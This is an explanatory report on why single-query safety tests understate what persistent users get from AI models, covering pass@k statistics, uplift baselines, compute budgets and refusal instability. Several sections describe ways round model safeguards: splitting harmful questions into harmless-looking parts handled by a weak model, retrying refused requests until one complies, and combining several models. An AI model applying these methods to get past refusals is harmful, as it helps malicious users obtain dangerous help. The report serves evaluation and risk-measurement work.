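# How persistence, retries and task splitting let people get more from AI than single-query tests measure

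## What does a single-query score measure, and what does it leave out?

Companies that build large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, test them before release for what they might help a malicious user do. Government bodies and academics run similar tests. A typical test is a set of questions or tasks on a dangerous subject, such as virology or breaking into computers. The tester gives the model each item once, usually with a limit on how much it may write, and reports the share of items it got right or the share it refused. Either number is a *single-query score*. These scores are easy to produce and repeat, and companies rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release. But people with a serious goal ask again, split the job into parts, compare one model's answer with another's, and keep going for days or weeks.

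A harmless example is someone with no engineering training who wants to build a small wheeled robot that can find its way around a flat. They could ask a model once for complete plans and build exactly what it returns. Or they could spend a month asking for help as they build. They might ask about motors, buy two, find that the battery can't drive both, report this and get a different circuit. When the control program crashes, they might paste in the error message, and later ask a second model why the robot turns left when it should turn right.

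As an invented example, suppose the design has twenty parts and the model gets each part right nine times in ten. A single request then produces a working robot about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). If the builder can see which parts fail and asks about those once more, at the same odds, the chance rises to 82%, and a third round takes it to 98%. If the model instead repeats the same wrong answers however often the builder asks, the chance stays at 12%. Two models with the same single-query score could therefore differ by a factor of eight in how often they give the builder a working robot after three rounds.

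The arithmetic also holds only if the builder notices the faults. A *verifier* is any means of telling whether an attempt or a partial result is correct, such as a test program, an expert or, in this case, a check that the wheel turns. Without one, the builder doesn't know which of the twenty parts to ask about again.

### What the percentages count

The standard single-query score for ability is *pass@1*, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the test. A related score, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For willingness, the standard score is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests that the model declines. Testers who try to get past refusals report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour.

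Attack success rates can measure different things in different papers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that papers usually count goals reached, not attacks that worked, and that they differ in how many tries each goal gets. In one of its examples, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival method against the same model. Their method counted as reaching a goal if the best of 392 responses was a success, while the rival got one response per goal. If each response has just a 1% chance of success, 392 of them will include at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison gives very little evidence about which method is better. A published attack success rate may therefore be a single-query score or may already include hundreds of retries, and Chouldechova and colleagues found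 that papers often leave this unclear.

A judge, either a person or another program, also has to decide what counts as success, and judges make mistakes that don't cancel out. In a worked example from the same paper, exactly half of the attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and to miss successful attacks on the other. The test requests can also be poorly chosen. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it lowers a model's refusal rate even though the answer is harmless.

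### Uplift depends on what one subtracts

Even an accurate score says little about danger if the person could have managed without the model. *Uplift* is the attacker's success rate with the AI system minus the success rate without it. The subtracted part is the *baseline*, and it should stand for the best alternative that the attacker already has. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as

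$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

T is a set of harmful tasks. The first term is the share of these tasks that an attacker completes by exploiting a strong model, which is capable but refuses openly harmful requests. The second is the share that a weak model completes when asked directly. The weak model is less capable, but the attacker controls it and it refuses nothing.

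An easy test cannot show much uplift, however good the strong model is. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. They used a simple jailbreak (an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse). Most of the models, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80%, leaving less than 20 points for a stronger model to add.

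The robot example shows how much the measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose 60% of novices finish the robot with the system's help. If 15% finish with only the internet, the uplift is 45 percentage points. If 50% finish with a free, weaker model, it is 10 points. If 70% finish with an engineer friend on the phone, the system is 10 points worse than the friend. All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. A loner probably has no engineer to call, while a state laboratory employs many.

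Developers have not settled on one baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that date. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, compares that model with the open and closed models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the first kind of baseline "pre-AI" and the second "post-AI".

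The post-AI baseline is reasonable because a model that adds nothing to what people can already download adds little risk, but the baseline rises with each release. If each of six releases adds five points over the one before, attackers end up thirty points above where they started, even though no single comparison shows more than five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It matters in practice because some companies' policies let them relax their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

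Even with an agreed baseline, uplift can be calculated in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the two success rates instead of subtracting them. A rise from 1% to 3% is then a threefold uplift, and a rise from 40% to 60% is only a 1.5-fold one, although the second adds ten times as many successes per hundred attempts. Neither the ratio nor the difference accounts for how many people try. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models a case in which AI draws less skilled newcomers into attempting difficult computer intrusions, and most of the newcomers fail. For example, if 100 experts succeed 20% of the time and 200 newcomers join them and succeed 5% of the time, the average success rate halves to 10%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 30.

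A baseline without AI is also getting harder to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) raises this problem for experiments with human participants, since search engines now include AI-written answers and a control group with "only the internet" may be getting help from AI. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations as of November 2026 still did not measure models systematically against any baseline.

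### Two reasons for a low score

A model that fails a dangerous task in a single-query test may be unable or unwilling to do it. People often confuse the two, and persistence affects each differently.

In a *capability gap*, the model could do the task with more attempts or more computing, but the test stopped too early to show it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare the usual arrangement of one submission and a tight limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers, mostly from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, let a model submit answers repeatedly and gave it a far larger token budget (the limit on the text it may read and write in one attempt) than published tests normally allow. In one condition the model learned only that its answer had been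 saved. In the other it learned whether the answer was right, which amounts to a perfect verifier. Resubmission raised scores on every benchmark where they studied it, and feedback helped much more on some than on others. On this evidence, a score depends on both the model and the test procedure.

A *safeguard gap* occurs when a model has the knowledge for a task and refuses the whole task, but answers its parts. *Safeguards* are the measures a provider uses against misuse: refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. To measure this gap cleanly, a tester needs questions that the model would get right if it were willing to answer, and most test sets don't include them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, two models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading misuse data set, so that set can't test refusals. Brown and colleagues therefore generated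 4,800 candidate questions and kept a question only if several capable models with few refusals agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models mostly got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions.

On those fifty, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly. The questions were multiple choice, so this is worse than guessing, and an attacker who relied on direct questions would have done better with the weak model. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, accuracy rose to between 45% and 51%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain GPT-5's low direct score. Splitting raised the score of the smaller model o3-mini, which refused far less, from 78% to about 82%. On questions that a model was willing to answer, splitting lowered accuracy. The gain therefore seems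 to come from getting past refusals, not from any extra thinking that splitting induces.

A test that scores refusals as wrong answers mixes the two gaps. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* when they ran models alone on a long virology task. This is reasonable for measuring what a customer gets from the product, but a zero could mean that the model couldn't answer or that it refused to. OpenAI measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and then assesses separately whether the safeguards hold. This design is better, but it doesn't remove either gap by itself. Testers can still stop testing the non-refusing version too early, or check the safeguards using only whole, openly harmful requests. OpenAI acknowledges the limit on capability testing and treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound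 on what users may later get out of the model.

### What a persistent person adds

Four things separate the month-long robot builder from the one-question test, and a malicious user can use all of them. The test leaves out *retries* because the tester records only the first answer, even if a second try would have succeeded. It leaves out *splitting* because it presents each task whole, the form the model is most likely to recognise and refuse. It leaves out *using several models* because it examines one at a time, so it never combines one model's knowledge with another's willingness to answer. It leaves out *integration*, the work of joining partial answers into something usable, because the tester marks each answer separately, and a fragment that is worthless alone scores zero or doesn't look harmful.

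### When the score is too high

All of this suggests that single-query scores understate what people can do with a model, but they can also overstate it. A benchmark gives the model a complete, clearly worded question that usually has one right answer, and people don't usually ask that way. *ChatBench* (2025) examines more than 300 conversations in which people working with the model GPT-4o ended up with the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly on its own in 50 out of 50 trials. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of them, the person's first real question was not a close rewording of the benchmark's. Because only failed conversations were selected, the figures help explain how help gets lost but not how often.

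Longer conversations don't reliably fix this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reanalyses an older set of multiple-choice experiments in which people who ended up with the right answer had taken 4.5 turns on average, and those who ended up wrong had taken 5.6. Hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the extra turns may not have caused the errors. Still, a person who can't judge an answer may talk a model out of a correct reply as easily as into one. Zhang and colleagues gave novices several models and up to 13 hours for the longest biology tasks, and the models working alone still often beat the novices who were using them.

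A single-query score also leaves out whether a person can carry out the physical work an answer describes. Someone may have a correct laboratory protocol but lack the manual skill to follow it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with models that did very well on biology benchmarks. It found no significant gain in how many novices completed the main sequence of tasks. Some of the difficulty was in querying the models. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but struggled to get accurate answers when a task called for specific materials.

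## How much do repeated attempts raise the chance of success?

The simplest way to persist is to ask again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

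A model that gets a task right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. If its success rate is one in ten thousand, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance, and if the rate is zero, more attempts don't help. In all three cases, a test that makes one attempt will almost always record a failure.

Nobody knows p in advance, so testers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious way is to divide successes by attempts and put the result into the formula, but this gives answers that are too low on average. The standard estimator, which Mark Chen and colleagues introduced for code-writing models in 2021, works from n attempts of which c succeeded:

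$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain only failures. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeded and the tester wants pass@5. Half of all groups of five include the success, so the estimate is 50%, while the obvious method gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, because each group of k attempts has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures, and averaging over groups doesn't change that expected value. It requires n to be at least k, because otherwise there are no groups of k to count.

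The n attempts also have to be complete, separate tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake of counting each check run on a single program as an attempt. A program that passes 4 of its 10 checks then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. In the paper's small pilot on five real software bugs, a coding system passed 80% of the checks on average but fixed only one bug.

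An attacker needs only one success, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A customer who relies on a model needs it to work every time, which is measured by pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) report only pass@1, often from a single run, and neither measure can be worked out from that. The two measures can also rank models differently. In *Bank-World* (2026), two models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. An Opus model solved six tasks all eight times and never solved eight, so it solved 17 at least once. A Gemini model solved no task all eight times but never solved only six, so it solved 19 at least once. The Opus model is clearly more dependable, but the Gemini model solved more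 tasks for a user who needs one success in eight tries. The difference of two tasks could be chance, but the Gemini results show that an unreliable model can still succeed for a user who can retry.

### Why the average isn't enough

The formula applies to one task, but tests report averages over many. Three invented sets of tasks, all with the same single-query score, show how putting an average score into the formula can give badly wrong results.

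| Tasks in the set | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Half have p = 0.2, half have p = 0 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| One in ten has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average success rate, pass@k is lower when tasks vary in difficulty, because extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which usually succeed the first time, and nothing on impossible ones. The average can therefore be used to calculate an upper limit on what independent retries can add.

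Real tests fall between these extremes. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks on the first attempt (38%), 17 within two attempts and 18 within three (62%). If every task had the same 38% chance of being solved on each attempt, three attempts would have solved about 76% of them. The model solved ten of the 18 tasks on every attempt, so retries could matter for only the other eight.

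*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the study that made this kind of measurement popular, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a coding model of the time, 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system then available fixed 43%. If every attempt at every bug had had a 15.9% chance of success, the model would have fixed practically all of them. The models are long out of date, but it is still true that retries can more than triple a score and leave many tasks unsolved.

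That study and a 2024 study of repeated jailbreak attempts both found that average success followed a power law. Roughly, once most tasks are solved, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Yet on each single task, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires very hard tasks to be distributed in roughly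 this way.

Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed attempts. Because there were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average, its attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a few

Testers can rarely make as many attempts as a determined group of attackers, so they want to make a few dozen and extrapolate. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, September 2026) proves that when a test makes n independent attempts at each task, the pooled counts of successes determine pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k up to n. For larger k, these counts generally leave a range of possible values, however many tasks the test contains.

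The three sets in the table above have the same average p, which is all that a test with one attempt per task can measure. A second attempt per task also measures the average of p², and therefore how much p varies between tasks. In general, n attempts per task measure the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, but pass@k depends on the averages of powers up to p^k. Adding tasks makes the first n averages more precise but doesn't provide the averages of higher powers.

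Singh and Singh constructed two collections of tasks that would give identical results in any test with 64 attempts per task. The unsolved share after k attempts falls slowly in one, as 1/(k + 1), and eventually falls exponentially in the other. They also built pairs of collections with identical counts but different power-law exponents. A power law fitted to 64 attempts per task may well be correct, but the fit can't establish that. Support has to come from making more attempts and checking whether the forecast holds.

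How much 16 attempts per task can reveal about 1,000 varies a great deal. Singh and Singh tested this on the public data from *Large Language Monkeys*, which has 10,000 attempts per task. Across four combinations of model and test set, the highest possible failure rate after 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. These ratios can mislead a reader who cares about how much an attacker could do, because a large ratio can come from a narrow range of success rates. The factor of 2,600 comes from a set of maths problems on which pass@1000 had to lie between 92% and almost 100%, while the factor of 1.5 comes from competition programming, where pass@1000 could be anywhere from 22% to 50%. With 64 attempts per task, both ranges shrank to a fraction of a percentage point. However, these ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks. With only 128 maths problems and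 16 attempts at each, a deliberately cautious 95% interval for pass@1000 typically ran from about 72% to 100%.

Forecasts beyond n therefore need an assumption about how difficulty varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes. They also make more attempts at the tasks that look hardest, because these determine the success rate at large k. On maths, programming and harmful requests, their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task than those of the older method, which draws a straight line through logarithms and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

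A smooth curve fitted to many problems can miss a single hard one. Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the results expected from 64 attempts at each of 127 school maths problems. It predicted that 0.001% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the better estimate was about 0.2%, so the fit overstated the model's ability. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from one problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. An average could similarly hide one dangerous task that is unusually easy for a model when the others are impossible for it.

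For jailbreaks, the beta assumption has worked fairly well so far. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, their forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. The obvious method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula, missed by 12.04 points. It gives no chance of success to a request that failed 100 times, so it underestimates success where more attempts matter most. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted a 77% success rate after 1,000 attempts, but the actual rate was 93%.

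The same experiments show that single-query scores can rank attacks in the wrong order. The attack that reached 93% initially had a lower success rate than another attack, but overtook it at about 15 attempts. The other attack had reached 75% after 1,000 attempts.

Some of this measured success may come from the judge's mistakes. Feng and colleagues treat the attack, the model's response and the judge's verdict as one random trial, so the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts along with the model's. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as harmful, a model that never complies will appear to comply with 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. Their two automated judges gave success rates of 98% and 88% for the same attack on a small Llama model. A forecast that accurately predicts the measured success rate can therefore still be wrong about how often the model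 complies.

A provider faces a related problem when many users send different requests once each. If request i has probability p_i of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). The riskiest few requests often account for most of the danger, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the largest of these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic. They generated up to 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances and worked out how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful answer. They then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities from a small sample to a larger one. Their misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

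Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it is too coarse for a test with a strict threshold. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a set sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute but isn't the same as the probability of usable help. The method also assumes that later requests resemble earlier ones, but Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may change their requests in response to what the model does.

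### Asking again after a refusal

Refusals also vary between attempts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model answered each request 20 times, five at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is. An automated judge labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of label across the 20 attempts.

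For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label over all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. A single response matched the majority label over five responses in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next word, and in 90.3% at the highest temperature. These figures are useful to a tester who wants to know how the model usually behaves, but they understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. If the model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, the majority label is "refusal", even though the attacker has the answer.

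Larsen also found that in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request (13%), at least one of the 20 responses gave full help. The median expected number of tries in these combinations was two. The unstable requests were also mostly among the less dangerous ones. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Some of the label changes came from the judge. For one model, it gave mixed labels on 9 of 154 requests where all five responses at temperature zero were identical. On the two models scored by two different judges, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 27% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only responses on which the judges agreed.

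Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared 3 responses per request with 100, on 90 requests at temperature zero. With 3 responses, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had almost equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. These failures include gibberish and answers that avoid the request without openly refusing it. The rates for harmful content alone were 1.3% and 5.4%.

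The number of responses can't fully explain that contrast. More responses make an average more precise, but they don't systematically raise or lower it. The safety score gives half credit for an answer that neither refuses nor helps much. Scored that way, the label shares from the 100-response test give about 0.92 and 0.88, well below the scores from three responses. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a difference in how the responses were judged. Repetition does show how many requests fail at least sometimes. For all four models Broadwater tested, fewer requests had a perfect record after 100 responses than after three.

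A few refusals in a row are weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a request. If it refuses three times out of three, the chance of compliance on each try could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty straight refusals lower that limit to 14%, and a hundred lower it to 3%. Even at 3% per try, an attacker with another hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, although each attempt also gives the provider another chance to notice.

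### When attempts fail together

All of these calculations treat attempts as independent. In one sense they nearly are, because the model has no memory of its earlier failures if a user sends the same request in a fresh conversation each time. But nobody knows p, and repeated failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose the robot builder from the first section asks which pin drives the motor on a circuit board released after the model's training ended. If the model has no way to look up the answer, it may guess differently each time, or give the same plausible wrong answer a hundred times. Each failure therefore gives the builder more reason to expect the next attempt to fail.

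In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, retries didn't help GPT-6 Astra on tasks labelled "stop". It got each task right either in all three attempts or in none, so its pass@3 equalled its pass^3. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents didn't get a single task right in all three attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* interprets this as a persistent weakness, though independent attempts with a low chance of success could produce the same result.

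*UpSkill* (2026) offers a rough correction. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts count as about nine, and no number counts as more than ten. The formula is only a heuristic. In the set where half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0, the correlation is 1/9, so ten attempts count as five and the predicted pass@10 is 41%, close to the true 45%. With unlimited attempts the prediction rises to 61%, although half the tasks are impossible.

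A person can also do better than independent resampling. Suppose the robot keeps turning left because of a wiring fault, and the model attributes the problem to software 19 times out of 20. When it does check the wiring, it finds the fault half the time. Each independent attempt then has a 2.5% chance of success, and ten attempts have a 22% chance. A builder who sees the first software fix fail and tells the model to look at the wiring has a 50% chance on the second attempt and a 75% chance of solving the problem by the third. For the unfamiliar circuit board, the builder can paste in the manufacturer's data sheet, which may make an impossible question easy. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods of this kind, in which later attempts use information from earlier ones. Forecasts from independent resampling can therefore be too low for someone who works out why the last answer failed,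 although they can be too high for someone who only resubmits the same question.

### Retrying steps instead of whole tasks

Most serious projects have several steps, and where a person retries can matter more than how often. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single run succeeds with probability 0.7^10, or 2.8%. Three complete runs raise this to 8.2%, provided there is some way to recognise a good one at the end.

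If the person can check each step right away and try it up to three times before moving on, a step fails only if all three tries fail. That happens 2.7% of the time, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.973^10, or 76%. This takes no more than about 14 tries at individual steps on average. Reaching 76% by repeating whole runs would take about 50 runs, or 500 steps, because the person has to redo the correct steps along with the wrong ones.

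The 76% depends entirely on the verifier. Without one, the person has three answers for each step but can't check which is right. Picking at random leaves each step at 70% and the whole task at 2.8%, the same as with a single attempt per step. Choosing the answer that at least two attempts agree on helps a little. At least two of the three are right 78% of the time, so the person completes all ten steps about 9% of the time, or somewhat more often if they guess when all three answers differ.

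An imperfect check helps, but less than a perfect one. If the person catches four out of five wrong steps and never rejects a right one, the chance of completing the task is 38%, half of what a perfect check allows. Checks also help less when they come late. A programmer can often test a step in seconds, but someone who discovers a mistake only when the finished product fails has to repeat the whole run. If the model can't do one of the ten steps at all, the chance is zero under all these schemes unless the person gets that step from somewhere else.

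## What does a fixed computing budget hide?

Every retry costs money, for testers and attackers alike, and testers usually control the cost by capping each attempt. The most common cap is a budget of tokens, which are word fragments. Agents use up tokens quickly because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps each time it acts. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 5 million.

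A *capability curve* shows performance at every budget up to the largest one tested. To draw it, the tester lets each run continue for a long time and notes how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. With N runs, the score at budget t is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where κ_i is the number of tokens that run i had used at its first success, and the indicator counts 1 if that number is within the budget and 0 if it isn't. Suppose five runs at a task succeed after 0.4 million tokens, 3 million, 12 million, never and never. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. If a curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in a July 2026 post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

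Readers often can't tell what token limit was used for a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 system cards, papers, leaderboards and announcements that reported scores on well-known benchmarks, and 42 of these sources gave no limit.

A tester can also use the same budget serially or in parallel. A *serial* test puts it all into one long attempt, in which the model can explore and can find and fix mistakes. A *parallel* test divides it among several short, independent attempts. Suppose the robot builder has 10 million tokens for a navigation program. If writing and debugging the program takes 3 million, one long attempt can succeed, but ten attempts of 1 million each will all fail. Suppose instead that the program needs only half a million tokens, but the model picks a hopeless approach 60% of the time and never abandons it. Then one long attempt succeeds 40% of the time, while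 at least one of ten short attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time.

### The June 2026 study

The most systematic evidence on these choices comes from McFadyen and colleagues. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The tests used five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The study also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five.

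Each model ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that the run could continue beyond its context window. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each wrong answer in runs with feedback, and after every answer in runs without it, the model was prompted to refine its work or try something different. A separate model ended the run if several submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer.

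The researchers then compared performance at the largest commonly used budget with performance at their own, larger budget. The table gives the average gain across models in percentage points (for HealthBench, in points on its own 100-point scale). The last column, calculated from the others, shows roughly how much performance improved per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the gain was spread evenly over the increase.

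| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
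| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference to scores. The gain on TerminalBench was also small, but the budget there rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving when their tokens ran out, so a much larger budget would probably have raised their scores further.

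The FrontierMath average is the least reliable. There are only twelve tasks, so solving one more adds more than 8 points to a score, and the gains varied between models by about as much as the average gain. The newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

AISI reports in its July post that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 points, but it measures them from larger starting budgets. Published tests use the equivalent of about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and about 0.9 million to 7.3 million on TerminalBench. The paper measures gains from the top of each range, while the post starts near the bottom. On SWE-Bench Pro, the paper's starting point is above the post's entire range. A tester who stops at 1 million tokens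 therefore misses a large gain, but going beyond 16 million would add almost nothing with this method.

The top of the range isn't always typical either. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the software budgets from limits on time or the number of steps. TerminalBench's 7.3 million tokens correspond to 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any of its tasks, but its median limit is 15 minutes.

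### Trying again within a run

Those comparisons allow resubmission at both budgets. Ordinary tests accept only one answer, which also hides gains. Scores rose from the first submission to the best one by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, about 10 on TerminalBench, and 6.4 on FrontierMath. These gains overlap with those from larger budgets, so the two can't be added together.

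HealthBench results show why testers have to examine both the token budget and the number of submissions allowed. Scores barely changed beyond 16,000 tokens, but they improved when the model could try again. Nearly all of that improvement came within three submissions, which probably fit inside the usual budget, so the limit holding scores down was the single submission.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points if it wasn't. The models had no tools for these questions and couldn't check their own work. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Feedback prompted the models to keep looking, and it took about 13 submissions to get most of the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model can run the code it has written, the difference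 was smaller, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success, although on TerminalBench it produced the gains in far fewer submissions.

A real user is unlikely to have this feedback where it helps most. A programmer can run a test, but someone who asks a model an obscure chemistry question usually doesn't have the answer key. Some of the 25.2 points may also come from guessing. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions so a model couldn't work through the options, but it can still guess when the answer is a small number.

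Even the 9.3 points without feedback are a generous estimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, whether or not anyone could tell which. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only one submission per run, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

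### One long attempt or ten short ones

The researchers also used their recorded runs to compare serial and parallel use of the same total budget. For each benchmark, they asked how often one run would succeed with the full budget, and how often at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth of it each.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
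| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
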